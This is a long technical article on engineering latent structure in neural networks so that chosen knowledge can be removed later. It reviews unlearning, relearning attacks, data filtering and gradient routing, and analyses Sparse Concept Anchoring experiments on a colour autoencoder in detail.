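# Building Known Structure into a Model's Representations During Training, to Control What It Learns and Uses

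## Why knowledge in a trained network is hard to control, and what structuring it in advance would change

Engineered latent structure is an arrangement of a neural network's internal representations or weights that developers specify in advance so that chosen content has a known location. The content may be a single concept, such as the colour red, or a whole body of knowledge, such as virology. The purpose is control after training, since developers who know where a piece of knowledge is stored can switch it off or delete it without searching for it. Ordinary training doesn't specify where knowledge will be stored, so much of the research on controlling trained models consists of attempts to locate it.

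### What a network computes, and where its concepts lie

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and runs the network on examples. For each example, a formula called the loss scores how far the output is from the right one. In a language model, the loss depends on how much probability the network gave to the next token (a word or word fragment) in a real text. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how much and in which direction a small change would move the loss, and the training program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nothing in this procedure specifies where the network stores what it learns. Trainers who want more than a low loss can use regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss, for instance on very large weights, so that the gradient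 reflects both.

A network computes intermediate lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and output. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the space in which a layer's activations lie is called that layer's latent space. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token position has one vector, called the residual stream, that is carried through all the layers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes contributions from early layers as persisting while later layers modify them.

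Many concepts appear to correspond to directions in such a space. In older word representations, for example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", suggesting that one direction represents gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of this idea, that networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version (some language models place the days of the week on a circle), while the weak version is hard to refute. The survey also describes an experiment in which researchers trained linear classifiers to read the board from the activations of a network trained on games of Othello. The classifiers were 62 to 75 per cent accurate at distinguishing black stones from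 white, but 99 per cent accurate at distinguishing "my" stones from "yours". Searching for a concept after training can therefore give poor results even when the network represents the relevant information, because the obvious way to define the concept may not match the network's.

Where a concept does have a direction, measuring and removing it takes one line of arithmetic. Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1. The dot product h·v measures how much of the concept h contains, and subtracting that amount removes it:

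h′ = h − (h·v)v

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) call this operation suppression in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. Suppose, in two dimensions, that v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the concept is gone. A second concept along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to v, measures 1 both before and after the edit. But a concept along (1, 0) drops from 2 to 0.8, an unintended loss of 60 per cent, because its direction overlaps with v.

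Overlaps of this kind are normal. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in small networks that training can fit in more features than that by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that superposition causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. The network can tolerate this because most features are absent from most inputs and later nonlinear steps filter out the small false readings, but someone who edits the network by subtracting a direction doesn't have this protection.

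Entanglement is the broader term for any sharing of representations or weights that makes removing one piece of content damage another. It can come from superposition or from overlap between the subjects themselves. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that making vaccines and developing biological weapons require some of the same knowledge. Arranging the model's representations more neatly would not fully separate the two.

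### Finding the knowledge afterwards

Post-hoc methods look for the content in a model that has already been trained. The lightest of them is the steering vector. Researchers average the activations from examples that show a behaviour, subtract the average from examples that do not, and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested such vectors on 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Steering works on average for many behaviours, but on some inputs it has no effect or the opposite of the intended one. It was more reliable when the training examples agreed on a direction and when the two groups of activations were well separated along it. Different prompt styles produced noticeably different vectors for the same behaviour, though they performed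 similarly. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable because a straight line is often a poor fit to the model's representation of the behaviour. If so, better ways of extracting the vector can only partly solve the problem.

Sparse autoencoders search more broadly. They are auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, ideally with each entry standing for one concept. Shi and colleagues describe how this fails. In the small language model GPT-2, one yes-or-no attribute of a sentence was spread over at least ten entries. In Gemma-2-2B, an entry for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short" because a more specific entry activated instead. Deleting the S entry would have missed that case, with no sign that anything remained.

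The same survey reports a benchmark that scores steering from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. Plain prompting averaged 0.894 and autoencoder directions 0.165. Later work that used labelled examples to choose the directions scored far higher, though still below prompting, so much of the gap came from picking the wrong dictionary entries. When someone who knows the task picks the entries, the edits can be selective. In one experiment, a classifier had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. A human annotator read the 67 dictionary entries that influenced the classifier and switched off the 55 that were unrelated to profession. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent, while switching off the same number of entries at random had no effect. The experiment covered only one spurious cue, in a model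 of 70 million parameters.

Unlearning goes further and changes the weights. The usual method raises the loss on forget data (text whose content should be removed) while keeping it low on retain data (text whose content should be kept). Another method, RMU, instead pushes the model's activations on forget data towards a random vector. Such methods succeed when measured in the ordinary way, by asking the model questions.

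Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only makes it harder to access. They count the answer to a question as removed only if the resulting weights would have looked the same had the answer been different. They collected facts that could not be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and ran unlearning on all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Because fine-tuning on the first group could not teach the model the second, any recovery on the second must come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning, for all three unlearning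 methods. Even a model that passed this test might still contain the facts, if unlearning had hidden each one in a different way.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the knowledge returns so readily. It tracked the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model through unlearning and relearning. Activations vary far more along a few dominant directions than along the many others. Unlearning shifted them mostly along the dominant directions, and relearning reversed those shifts first, often by more than 90 per cent. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to cyberattacks, the unlearning method RMU cut accuracy from 57.6 to 28.7 per cent, close to chance, and relearning restored it to 54.6. RMU also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 12 points. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language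 Models* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of model behaviour, with existing methods tending either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model too much.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reviews evidence that an erased fact can survive in paraphrases and in other facts that imply it, so a model that no longer recalls the fact directly can still work it out. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) says that methods that edit features or steer activations assume sensitive information is stored in identifiable places, and conjectures that hidden states keep information that no longer appears in the outputs. Training a model to refuse has a similar weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports the view that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities but leaves them intact.

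None of this proves that post-hoc removal must fail, and the methods are improving. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) first located the components that look facts up, then confined the unlearning to them. The result resisted relearning better and did less collateral damage than edits placed by other means. Xiao and colleagues steered the changes away from the dominant directions and added two further techniques. Their model scored 25.9 per cent on the cyberattack test and only 31.6 per cent after relearning, and it kept almost all of its general knowledge. This is a large advance on RMU, but the result covers only one attack of one size. The case against relying on such methods is that they depend on searching a structure nobody designed, and nobody can check whether the search was complete except by attacking the model and seeing what knowledge returns.

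### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering avoids the search by keeping unwanted text out of the training data, so the model learns much less of the unwanted knowledge in the first place. The strongest demonstration is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Both of its filters begin with a list of technical terms. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 per cent of the total, pass without further checks. The stronger filter discards the rest, while the weaker one uses a small classifier to recheck flagged documents from the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

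The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests, and they scored at chance on questions about biological threats posed without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the filtered-out material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly eroded those added safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

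Filtering training data has limits as a safeguard. The filtered models could still use an answer when given a passage containing it, so a model with a search tool can look up what was left out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for propensities such as toxicity, which do not depend on precise facts from a small set of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

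Two practical difficulties matter more when developers want to control what a model knows rather than just keep knowledge out of it. The first is inaccurate labels. Filters remove some data they should keep and keep some they should remove, and even small leaks can matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases in documents selected for being English. Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens instead of whole documents.

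The other difficulty is that filtering withholds knowledge from every user. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to want the virology that a public chatbot should lack. Roland and colleagues call training a separate model for each set of permitted capabilities a gold standard for this kind of access control, but a prohibitively expensive one. Four sensitive topics, each allowed or withheld, would require sixteen training runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* names the amount of computation required as the main limitation of filtering and safety training in general. Given the 1 per cent that O'Brien and colleagues spent on their filter, however, this limitation applies mainly to additional models, since a developer about to train one model anyway can filter its data at little extra expense.

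### The alternative and its two premises

The alternative is to let the model learn the material but decide beforehand where it is represented. Fraser and Wielopolski hypothesise that if training fixes a few concepts at chosen places in latent space and lets everything else organise itself, related content should gather around those places, since such content tends to cluster. Later interventions would then not have to search for it. The researchers offer several reasons for expecting this to work. The two most important are that representations set early in training are hard to reshape later, and that only a small share of what a model knows needs control, so fixing its place should not interfere with learning the rest.

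For the first, they rely on *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017), which borrowed an idea from the study of vision. A kitten deprived of sight in one eye during an early period never sees properly with that eye. Achille and colleagues trained a network to classify small photographs, blurring them for the first part of training and then continuing for 160 passes through sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never reached normal accuracy, and its final error was up to three times the normal figure. Blurring for a fixed number of passes did the most harm during the phase of fastest learning and almost none later. Replacing the pictures with pure noise did less damage than blurring them, which suggests that a wrong structure is harder to repair than no structure.

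They also estimated how strongly the output depended on the weights in each layer. This dependence rose steeply at first and then declined. After that early phase, its distribution across the layers barely changed, even when the data did. They call this a loss of "Information Plasticity". A later paper, *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), found critical periods in much simpler networks, so the effect does not depend on the details of image classifiers.

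It is uncertain how far the findings on critical periods carry over to language models, and one of the original experiments suggests they may not. The network recovered fully from training on upside-down photographs or shuffled labels once the change was reversed. Achille and colleagues conclude that critical periods depend on low-level features of the data, not high-level ones, while most of what a developer would want to control in a language model seems high-level.

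Some evidence from language models suggests that knowledge learned later in training is easier to remove. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. Two held up, with less than 35 per cent of the knowledge recovered, whereas none held up for facts learned in pretraining. The result comes from one data set, and they treat it with caution. Less directly, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports that linear classifiers can pick out concepts related to trustworthiness early in pretraining, though this does not establish that those concepts are hard to change later.

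The hypothesis could still hold if the premise turned out to be false, because knowing in advance where knowledge is stored would still remove the need to search for it. But developers could then install the structure in a finished model by fine-tuning, which takes far less compute, and the argument for building it in from the start would be much weaker.

The second premise is easier to believe but harder to measure. Fraser and Wielopolski point to the millions of features that sparse autoencoders found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which few concerned safety. Such dictionaries split and merge concepts, so counting their entries gives only a rough measure. The filtering experiment gives another rough measure. In it, 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents contained two or more terms from the list on biological threats, and in the last phase of training the classifier restored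 almost half of the flagged documents. One topic therefore touches a few per cent of the text, most of it probably innocuous, though several such topics would add up. Entanglement is a greater worry, because a concept that is a tiny part of what a model knows can still share its foundations with much that the model must keep.

### Where the structure can go

Trainers can impose structure on the activations, on the architecture or on the weights, and the choice decides what they can later switch off.

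Anchoring shapes activations by adding a penalty to the loss. For labelled examples of a concept, the penalty is small when the activation lies near a direction chosen in advance and grows as the activation moves away from it. All other examples contribute only to the ordinary loss. Anchoring requires little change to the network, and v in the suppression formula is known after training without a search. However, the penalty alone does not prevent the network from also carrying the same information elsewhere.

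An architectural constraint is stricter. The designer inserts a component whose units stand for named concepts and makes the predictions pass through it, as in concept bottleneck models, which in their original form need a label for every concept. A related method, concept whitening, rotates the axes of a layer to align them with named concepts. If the output depends only on the named units, the effect of setting one to zero can be calculated. This guarantee is limited by the list of concepts, because a model needs another channel for whatever the list omits if it is to stay capable, and unwanted content can pass through that channel too.

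The remaining option controls which weights learn from which data, without changing the loss. In this technique, called gradient routing, each training example's gradient may change only the parts of the network assigned to its topic. Roland and colleagues, for instance, attach small extra modules to a transformer, update the virology module on virology papers, and remove it when a user should not have access to virology knowledge. Deleting weights is a stronger intervention than editing activations because what the deleted weights held is no longer there to recover. Its success depends on how much of the topic the shared weights also learned.

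### What precise control has to mean

A useful test of control takes several measurements on the same edited model, to check both that the target knowledge is gone and that everything else is preserved. Either result alone is easy to get, since scrambling the model removes any target and leaving it unchanged preserves everything else.

A model edited to forget some data should be compared with a model that never saw that data. Zero is seldom the right target score, because a model without the knowledge can still get some answers right. On a test with four options, guessing gives 25 per cent on average, and general knowledge raises the score somewhat. If the edited model scores well below the one that never saw the data, it has probably learned to avoid the right answers, which it could only do if it still knew them.

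Removing knowledge from a model must leave related knowledge intact, and average scores can hide a failure to do this. If the target is virology, the informative test is the rest of biology, where overlap is most likely. A broad exam in which biology is one subject among dozens will barely show the damage. In an image-generation case that Shi and colleagues describe, autoencoders had located the unwanted concept correctly, but erasing it still left visible artefacts in 43 to 61 per cent of the pictures, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for the untouched generators.

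The removed knowledge must also be hard to relearn. Any model can learn virology from enough virology text, so the difficulty of relearning has to be judged against a reference. Deeb and Roger object that the number of fine-tuning steps alone does not show whether knowledge was hidden or removed. A model trained on filtered data with the same budget provides the reference, and removal is good to the extent that relearning takes as much training as learning the first time. Claims about removal should also state the size of the attack, because a method that withstands fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, as in Roland and colleagues, may not withstand the 300 million used by O'Brien and colleagues.

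How much this last requirement matters depends on who holds the weights. Suppression leaves the weights intact, so anyone with a copy of the model can omit the subtraction. A company that serves the model only over the internet can keep the subtraction in place, so its remaining concern is whether a user can get around the edit through prompts alone.

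## Sparse Concept Anchoring in a colour autoencoder

Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher in Melbourne, developed anchoring on a network with a few hundred weights that only reproduces colours. Fraser described the first experiments in 2025 in a series of posts that includes *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*. Fraser and Patryk Wielopolski then described the full method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, in a paper in the proceedings of a 2026 workshop on geometry in representation learning.

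The network is an autoencoder, which passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. The input is a colour, given as three numbers between 0 and 1 for its red, green and blue channels. The encoder turns these into four latent numbers, and the decoder turns those back into three channels. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between input and output across the three channels. For example, if pure red (1, 0, 0) is reconstructed as black (0, 0, 0), the error is 1/3.

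Fraser chose colour because the right answers are known in advance. Every colour has exact values, and removing red should harm orange somewhat and blue not at all. A few plots also show the whole latent space. Fraser warns that this simplicity may make the method look more effective than it is, since colours already have a tidy geometry that concepts in language may lack.

Fraser first trained on six colours, the primaries and secondaries, intending to fix their places before adding the rest. According to *side quests in curriculum learning and regularization*, about a quarter of those runs ended with the colours out of order, and the damage happened during the six-colour phase. Training on all the colours from the start fixed the problem. Fraser connects this with the critical periods that Achille and colleagues found in image classifiers. The result fits the premise that early structure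 is hard to undo, but it also counts against teaching a network its important concepts first.

Another failure came from conflicting penalties. One penalised latent vectors for having any length other than 1, to keep them on a sphere, while another pushed pairs of vectors apart in straight lines, which drove them off it. The total loss climbed from about 1 to nearly 10,000. Fraser resolved the conflict by replacing the straight-line push with a penalty on the angle between vectors, which spread them out along the sphere's surface.

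### The training objective

In the final version, the network rescales every latent vector to length 1 before decoding it, so no penalty on length is necessary. All latent vectors then lie on the surface of a unit sphere, and the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them. With three latent numbers, that surface would have only two dimensions. Colours vary along three channels, so the network needs four latent numbers.

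Fraser and Wielopolski train the network on a sum of penalties:

L = reconstruction error + λ_sep · S + Σ λ_c · Ω_c

S is a separation term, each Ω_c is a term for one concept, and each λ is a weight that sets how much its term counts. The separation term is the average, over all pairs of examples in a batch of 64, of

(zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰

where z is a rescaled latent vector. The exponent makes the penalty extremely local. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99, about 8 degrees apart, contribute 0.37, while two with a cosine of 0.9, about 26 degrees apart, contribute 0.00003. The term therefore stops colours from piling up on one another but has almost no influence on their arrangement otherwise.

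The anchor term applies to examples with a label for the concept:

Ω_anchor = 1 − z · v

Here v is the anchor, a direction chosen in advance, which is (1, 0, 0, 0) for red. The penalty is 0 when an example lies on the anchor, 1 when it is at right angles to it, and 2 when it is at the opposite point of the sphere.

Some concepts need more room than a single direction. Hue, for instance, runs in a circle. For these there is a subspace term, which adds up the squares of the coordinates outside a chosen set of dimensions:

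Ω_subspace = Σ zᵢ², over every dimension i outside the set

It draws labelled examples into the chosen dimensions but lets training determine how they are arranged there. In the main experiment, the researchers applied it to vibrant colours using the first two dimensions, where the colours formed a recognisable colour wheel with red at the anchor.

Both terms have a repelling version. The anti-anchor term, max(0, z · v), penalises any example within 90 degrees of the direction v. The anti-subspace term sums the squares of an example's coordinates in the chosen dimensions, which pushes examples out of those dimensions. Both repelling terms are meant to clear space, so they apply to every example and need no labels.

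### Labels and schedules

The labels are deliberately unreliable, to imitate the labelling of text from the internet. Each time a colour with channels r, g and b comes up in training, the program gives it the label "red" with probability

p = 0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

Pure red gets the label on 8 per cent of its appearances, orange (1, 0.5, 0) on 0.8 per cent, and yellow on 0.03 per cent. In Fraser's first version, pure red got it half the time. Over a whole run, about 83 of 96,064 examples (0.09 per cent) carry the label.

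That figure is the paper's most striking claim about how little labelling the method needs, but it doesn't transfer simply to text. The 96,064 examples are repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour comes up about 188 times and pure red receives its label about 15 times. By the formula, about twenty colours, or 4 per cent of the grid, should receive the label at least once. A language model sees much of its training text only once or a few times, so labelling the same share would mostly mean labelling different passages. For the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their filtering experiment, 0.09 per cent is about 500 million tokens. The colour experiments don't show whether a language model would need a larger or smaller share. In the published abstract, Fraser and Wielopolski limit the claim with the words "in our setting".

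The noise in the labels is also easy to tolerate. Most of it consists of missing labels, and the colours that wrongly receive one are nearly always close to red. A program that labels text for deception would sometimes mark unrelated passages, but the colour labels contain almost no errors of that kind.

Each λ follows a schedule over the 1,500 training steps. In the main experiment, the separation weight stays low and steady for the first half and then fades, while the anchor weight peaks midway. All the weights reach zero at step 1,425, so the last 75 steps train reconstruction alone. In the design that uses repulsion, the anti-subspace weight starts at 0.25 to clear the red dimension. The anchor weight overtakes it at around step 200, and the anti-subspace weight falls to 0.003 by step 750.

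Fraser and Wielopolski needed these schedules in every experiment because they found no fixed weights that worked. They tuned the schedules by hand while watching plots of the latent space change. This is practical with four or five dimensions but not with the thousands in a residual stream, so larger models would need another tuning method. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the work, they report that the concept terms in the more complicated design needed only ten settings, and they expect language models to need about as many per concept. They also acknowledge that 96,064 examples is a lot of training for such a simple network.

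### Suppressing red

The anchored design uses attraction only. Once it is trained, suppression subtracts the red component from the latent vector after the rescaling step. Pure red sits at v, so the subtraction leaves (0, 0, 0, 0), the centre of the sphere, which the decoder never received in training. Its output then depends only on its biases, the constants that it adds whatever the input. If these produce a middle grey of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the error for red is

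⅓ [(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] = ¼

The measured error rises from 0.00 to 0.28.

The value ¼ is an estimate that depends on the assumption about grey. Fraser and Wielopolski describe it as a theoretical bound, but the measured error exceeds it, and the maximum possible error is 1, which would occur if red came out as cyan (0, 1, 1). In two of their other models, the error after suppression was 0.23 and 0.21. The errors vary around ¼, as expected if each trained network has a somewhat different default output.

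The method does not control that default. In *Experiment 2.5*, an earlier trial with red as the only anchor, suppressed red came out as middle grey and a reddish orange came out green. In the experiment before that, red became a dull, dark red. Fraser and Wielopolski agree that a controlled replacement would be better and suggest substituting an optimised constant for the component that suppression removes.

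They also predict how much suppressing red should increase the error for each of the other colours. Let c = z · v be the alignment of a colour's latent vector z with the anchor v. Suppression moves z by exactly c. If the decoder is roughly linear over that distance, the output shifts in proportion to c, and the squared error grows as c². If training also aligns each colour with the anchor in proportion to the colour's similarity to red, the error should grow with the square of that similarity.

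For pure hues, the paper's measure of similarity falls linearly from 1 at red to 0 at 90 degrees around the colour wheel. Orange, at 30 degrees, scores 2/3, and yellow, at 60 degrees, scores 1/3. Multiplying red's error of 0.284 by the squared similarity gives predicted errors of 0.126 for orange and 0.032 for yellow. *Experiment 2.4.1*, the notebook for this model, lists 0.154 and 0.046, which are slightly higher but follow the predicted pattern. Across all the test colours, the squared similarity accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in error (R² = 0.99).

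This is a good result, though more empirical than the derivation suggests. Red moves all the way from the surface of the sphere to its centre, which is a long way for a linear approximation to hold. The researchers use R² to measure selectivity, but it doesn't measure how much of the concept is gone. An edit with a tenth of the effect, spread over the colours in the same proportions, would get the same R², so the score is informative only alongside the error for red itself.

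Cyan lies opposite red on the colour wheel, at about (−1, 0, 0, 0). The paper's main text gives suppression as z − (z · v)v, which is also zero for cyan, where z = −v. Cyan should therefore be removed along with red, but its error does not rise at all.

The explanation is in an appendix, where the formula has an extra factor:

z′ = z − h(α)(z · v)v, with α = max(0, z · v)

The factor h sets the strength of suppression, and α is zero for any colour on the far side of the sphere from red. Suppression can therefore leave cyan alone. The appendix gives the strength in the main experiment as h(α) = α, but that does not fit the results. A colour with an alignment of 0.5 would lose only half of its red component, and the error would grow with the fourth power of the alignment instead of the square. The code in *Experiment 2.4.1* removes the entire red component when the alignment is positive and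 nothing when it is negative:

z′ = z − max(0, z · v)v

This version leaves cyan intact and also yields the squared law. Suppression in the anchored design is selective only with this version, because training did nothing to keep cyan off red's axis.

The intervention also damages orange, whose error is more than half of red's. Its average squared error of 0.154 means that a typical channel is off by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fraser and Wielopolski regard this as correct, since orange is partly red. But a developer who wants to remove knowledge of biological weapons and keep knowledge of vaccine research needs to remove one concept without damaging a related one. The general form of h helps somewhat, because the operator can set an alignment threshold below which suppression does nothing, but it cannot separate two concepts that training has placed equally close to the anchor.

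### Deleting red

Suppression is easy to undo, so the researchers also tried ablation. They zeroed the encoder weights and bias that produce the first latent number, and the decoder weights that multiply it.

Ablation takes effect before the rescaling step, and this changes what happens to red. Suppose that the latent vector for a red input is about (0.999, 0.03, 0.04, 0). Ablation turns it into (0, 0.03, 0.04, 0), and the network then stretches this to length 1, giving (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). A remainder that made up 5 per cent of the vector's length becomes the whole vector, and red comes out as whatever colour lies in that direction. If that colour is random, with each channel spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected error is

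⅓ E[(1 − r)² + g² + b²] = ⅓ (⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) = ⅓

since the average of the square of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 is ⅓.

In the anchored design, ablation raises red's error by 0.33 and cyan's by 0.34. Deleting a coordinate removes its negative values along with its positive ones, so ablating red also removes everything near cyan. The researchers had predicted this for the red–cyan axis in *Experiment 2.6*. The effect does not depend on the colour wheel, because cyan's error also rose by 0.25 in a model without the subspace term for vibrant colours.

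The table shows how much the error increases for individual colours in the anchored design (*Experiment 2.4.1*) and the isolated design (*Experiment 2.9.1*). The isolated design uses repulsion to keep other colours off red's axis.

| Colour | Anchored, suppression | Anchored, ablation | Isolated, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
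| Lime | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 |
| Azure | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 |
| Magenta | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.124 |
| Light grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The close match between red's error and ⅓ is weaker evidence than it seems, because a trained network sends pure red to one particular colour rather than a random sample, and a single case cannot test an average. In the anchored model, the error after ablation equals ⅓ to seven decimal places. Red would give exactly that error if it came out as pure black, yellow or magenta, each of which differs completely from red in one channel and matches it in the other two. This is a more likely explanation for such an exact match than a random direction.

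The first attempt to protect cyan, *Experiment 2.8*, failed. Fraser kept four latent dimensions and added only an anti-anchor term at (−1, 0, 0, 0). The space opposite red emptied as intended, but some pinks, greys and greens moved into red's half of the sphere, where ablation damaged them. The largest error reached 0.74, and the median rose from 0.00001 to 0.044.

Fraser suspected that the network was too small for so many constraints, so *Experiment 2.9* used one with an extra latent dimension and more layers. At least the extra dimension was needed. Deleting the first of four coordinates, which is reserved for red, leaves the latent vectors on an ordinary sphere, whose surface has two dimensions. Colours vary in three dimensions, so the network cannot keep nearly all of them distinct there. With five coordinates, deleting one leaves a three-dimensional surface, which is enough.

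The isolated design has five latent dimensions, and its encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers of ten units. Anchor attraction draws labelled reds to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), an anti-anchor term pushes every example away from the opposite point, and an anti-subspace term pushes every example out of the first dimension. Because the anti-subspace term also acts on reds, its weight has to be strong early, to clear the first dimension, and weak later, so that reds can move into it. Ablation of the trained network raises red's error by 0.34 and does not worsen cyan's. Greys get slightly worse. Light grey's error of about 0.0025 means that a typical channel is off by 5 per cent of its range, but this change is lost to rounding in the paper's main table.

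Here the error follows the cube of the similarity to red more closely than the square, with an R² of 0.98. Fraser and Wielopolski did not derive the cube, but they suspect that it results from the rescaling step, and the geometry supports this. If a colour has alignment c with the red axis, deleting that axis and rescaling moves its latent vector by a squared distance of 2 − 2√(1 − c²), which is 1 − √(1 − c²) as a fraction of the value for red. At c = 2/3 this fraction is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for the cube and 0.44 for the square. However, the measured error for orange is 42 per cent of red's, so the decoder also affects the error and the cubic law is only a rough description.

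All these figures come from selected networks. The researchers trained each design 60 times from different random starting weights. They kept the runs on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other run beat on selectivity, reconstruction and placement of the concept all at once. From these, they chose the most selective. The choice hardly mattered for suppression in the anchored design, where selectivity averaged 0.95 across the 60 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a minimum of 0.88.

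For ablation in the isolated design, results varied widely between training runs. The score for how closely damage tracked similarity to red averaged 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.98, so in at least one run the damage had almost nothing to do with similarity to red. Training sixty networks and keeping the best is reasonable when each run takes a minute or two on one processor. A developer who can afford to train a large language model only once would have to hope for a good run or find out what distinguishes the good ones.

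The method also works on a concept with more than one dimension, though less precisely. In another experiment, the researchers drew vibrant colours into the first two of four dimensions, with no anchor for red, and then deleted both dimensions. The listed errors for saturated colours rose by 0.16 to 0.33, while black, grey and white were unaffected. Each hue collapsed towards a grey, which was darker for red, green and blue and brighter for yellow, cyan and magenta. *Experiment 2.7.1* reports an average selectivity of 0.82 over 60 runs, with a range of 0.62 to 0.91.

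### Predicted side effects and possible recovery

In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, Fraser and Wielopolski claim that the side effects of ablation are "bounded analytically from geometry", whereas other methods must measure them afterwards. Fraser's funding proposal, *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, goes further, saying that developers can work out these bounds before they intervene. The experiments don't yet support this. The values of ¼ and ⅓ are expected errors for red, the target, and don't measure damage to other colours.

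A developer who knows a latent vector's alignment with the anchor can calculate from geometry how far an edit will move it. But training determines how other concepts align with the anchor, so the developer still has to measure those alignments. The effect on the output also depends on how sharply the decoder responds to a change in its input. A bound on that effect would combine the alignment with the decoder's greatest sensitivity, which is feasible to calculate for a network this small, but the paper does not do so. For now, anchoring gives a good prediction of which colours an edit will damage, which is more than a developer gets from a direction of unknown origin.

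It is also unclear how much better anchoring works than searching for a concept after training. The problem that motivates the method hardly arises in this network, since anyone could find red in an ordinary colour autoencoder by feeding it pure red and reading off the latent vector. The paper includes no comparison with suppression along a direction found this way. Its suppression results show that training can put a concept in a chosen place with little loss in reconstruction quality, but not that this works better than looking for the concept later. The case for the isolated design is stronger, because a search after training cannot find an axis that only red uses if training has not produced one. A comparison with gradient routing would also be useful. Fraser and Wielopolski have since acknowledged it as a closely related method that they missed when reviewing the literature.

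The colour network also suits ablation because everything the decoder receives passes through the one layer where the anchor is applied, so no other path can carry information about red around the edit. Transformers, which Fraser turned to next, have many such paths.

Fraser and Wielopolski concede that ablation could leave traces that help an attacker, and that the orderly geometry of an anchored network might make them easier to find. After ablation, a red input's latent vector keeps only its small values in the other dimensions, so it is unusually short before rescaling. Someone with the weights could search for inputs that produce short vectors and learn what the developer had removed. The researchers also tried pruning, which deletes the dimension from the network instead of filling it with zeros. Pruning produces the same errors as ablation and hides the gap left by the zeroed dimension,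 but they expect the missing concept to have left traces in the remaining dimensions.

In *Experiment 2.6*, Fraser hoped that deleting a concept would make it harder to teach the network again. The paper includes no test of this, and there is reason to doubt it. Ablation in the isolated design sets only 21 numbers to zero: ten weights and a bias that produce the red coordinate, and ten weights that read it. It leaves intact the earlier encoder layers, which learned to tell red from other colours, and the later decoder layers, which learned to reproduce it, so retraining might have to restore little more than those 21 numbers.

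## Anchoring one concept in a small transformer

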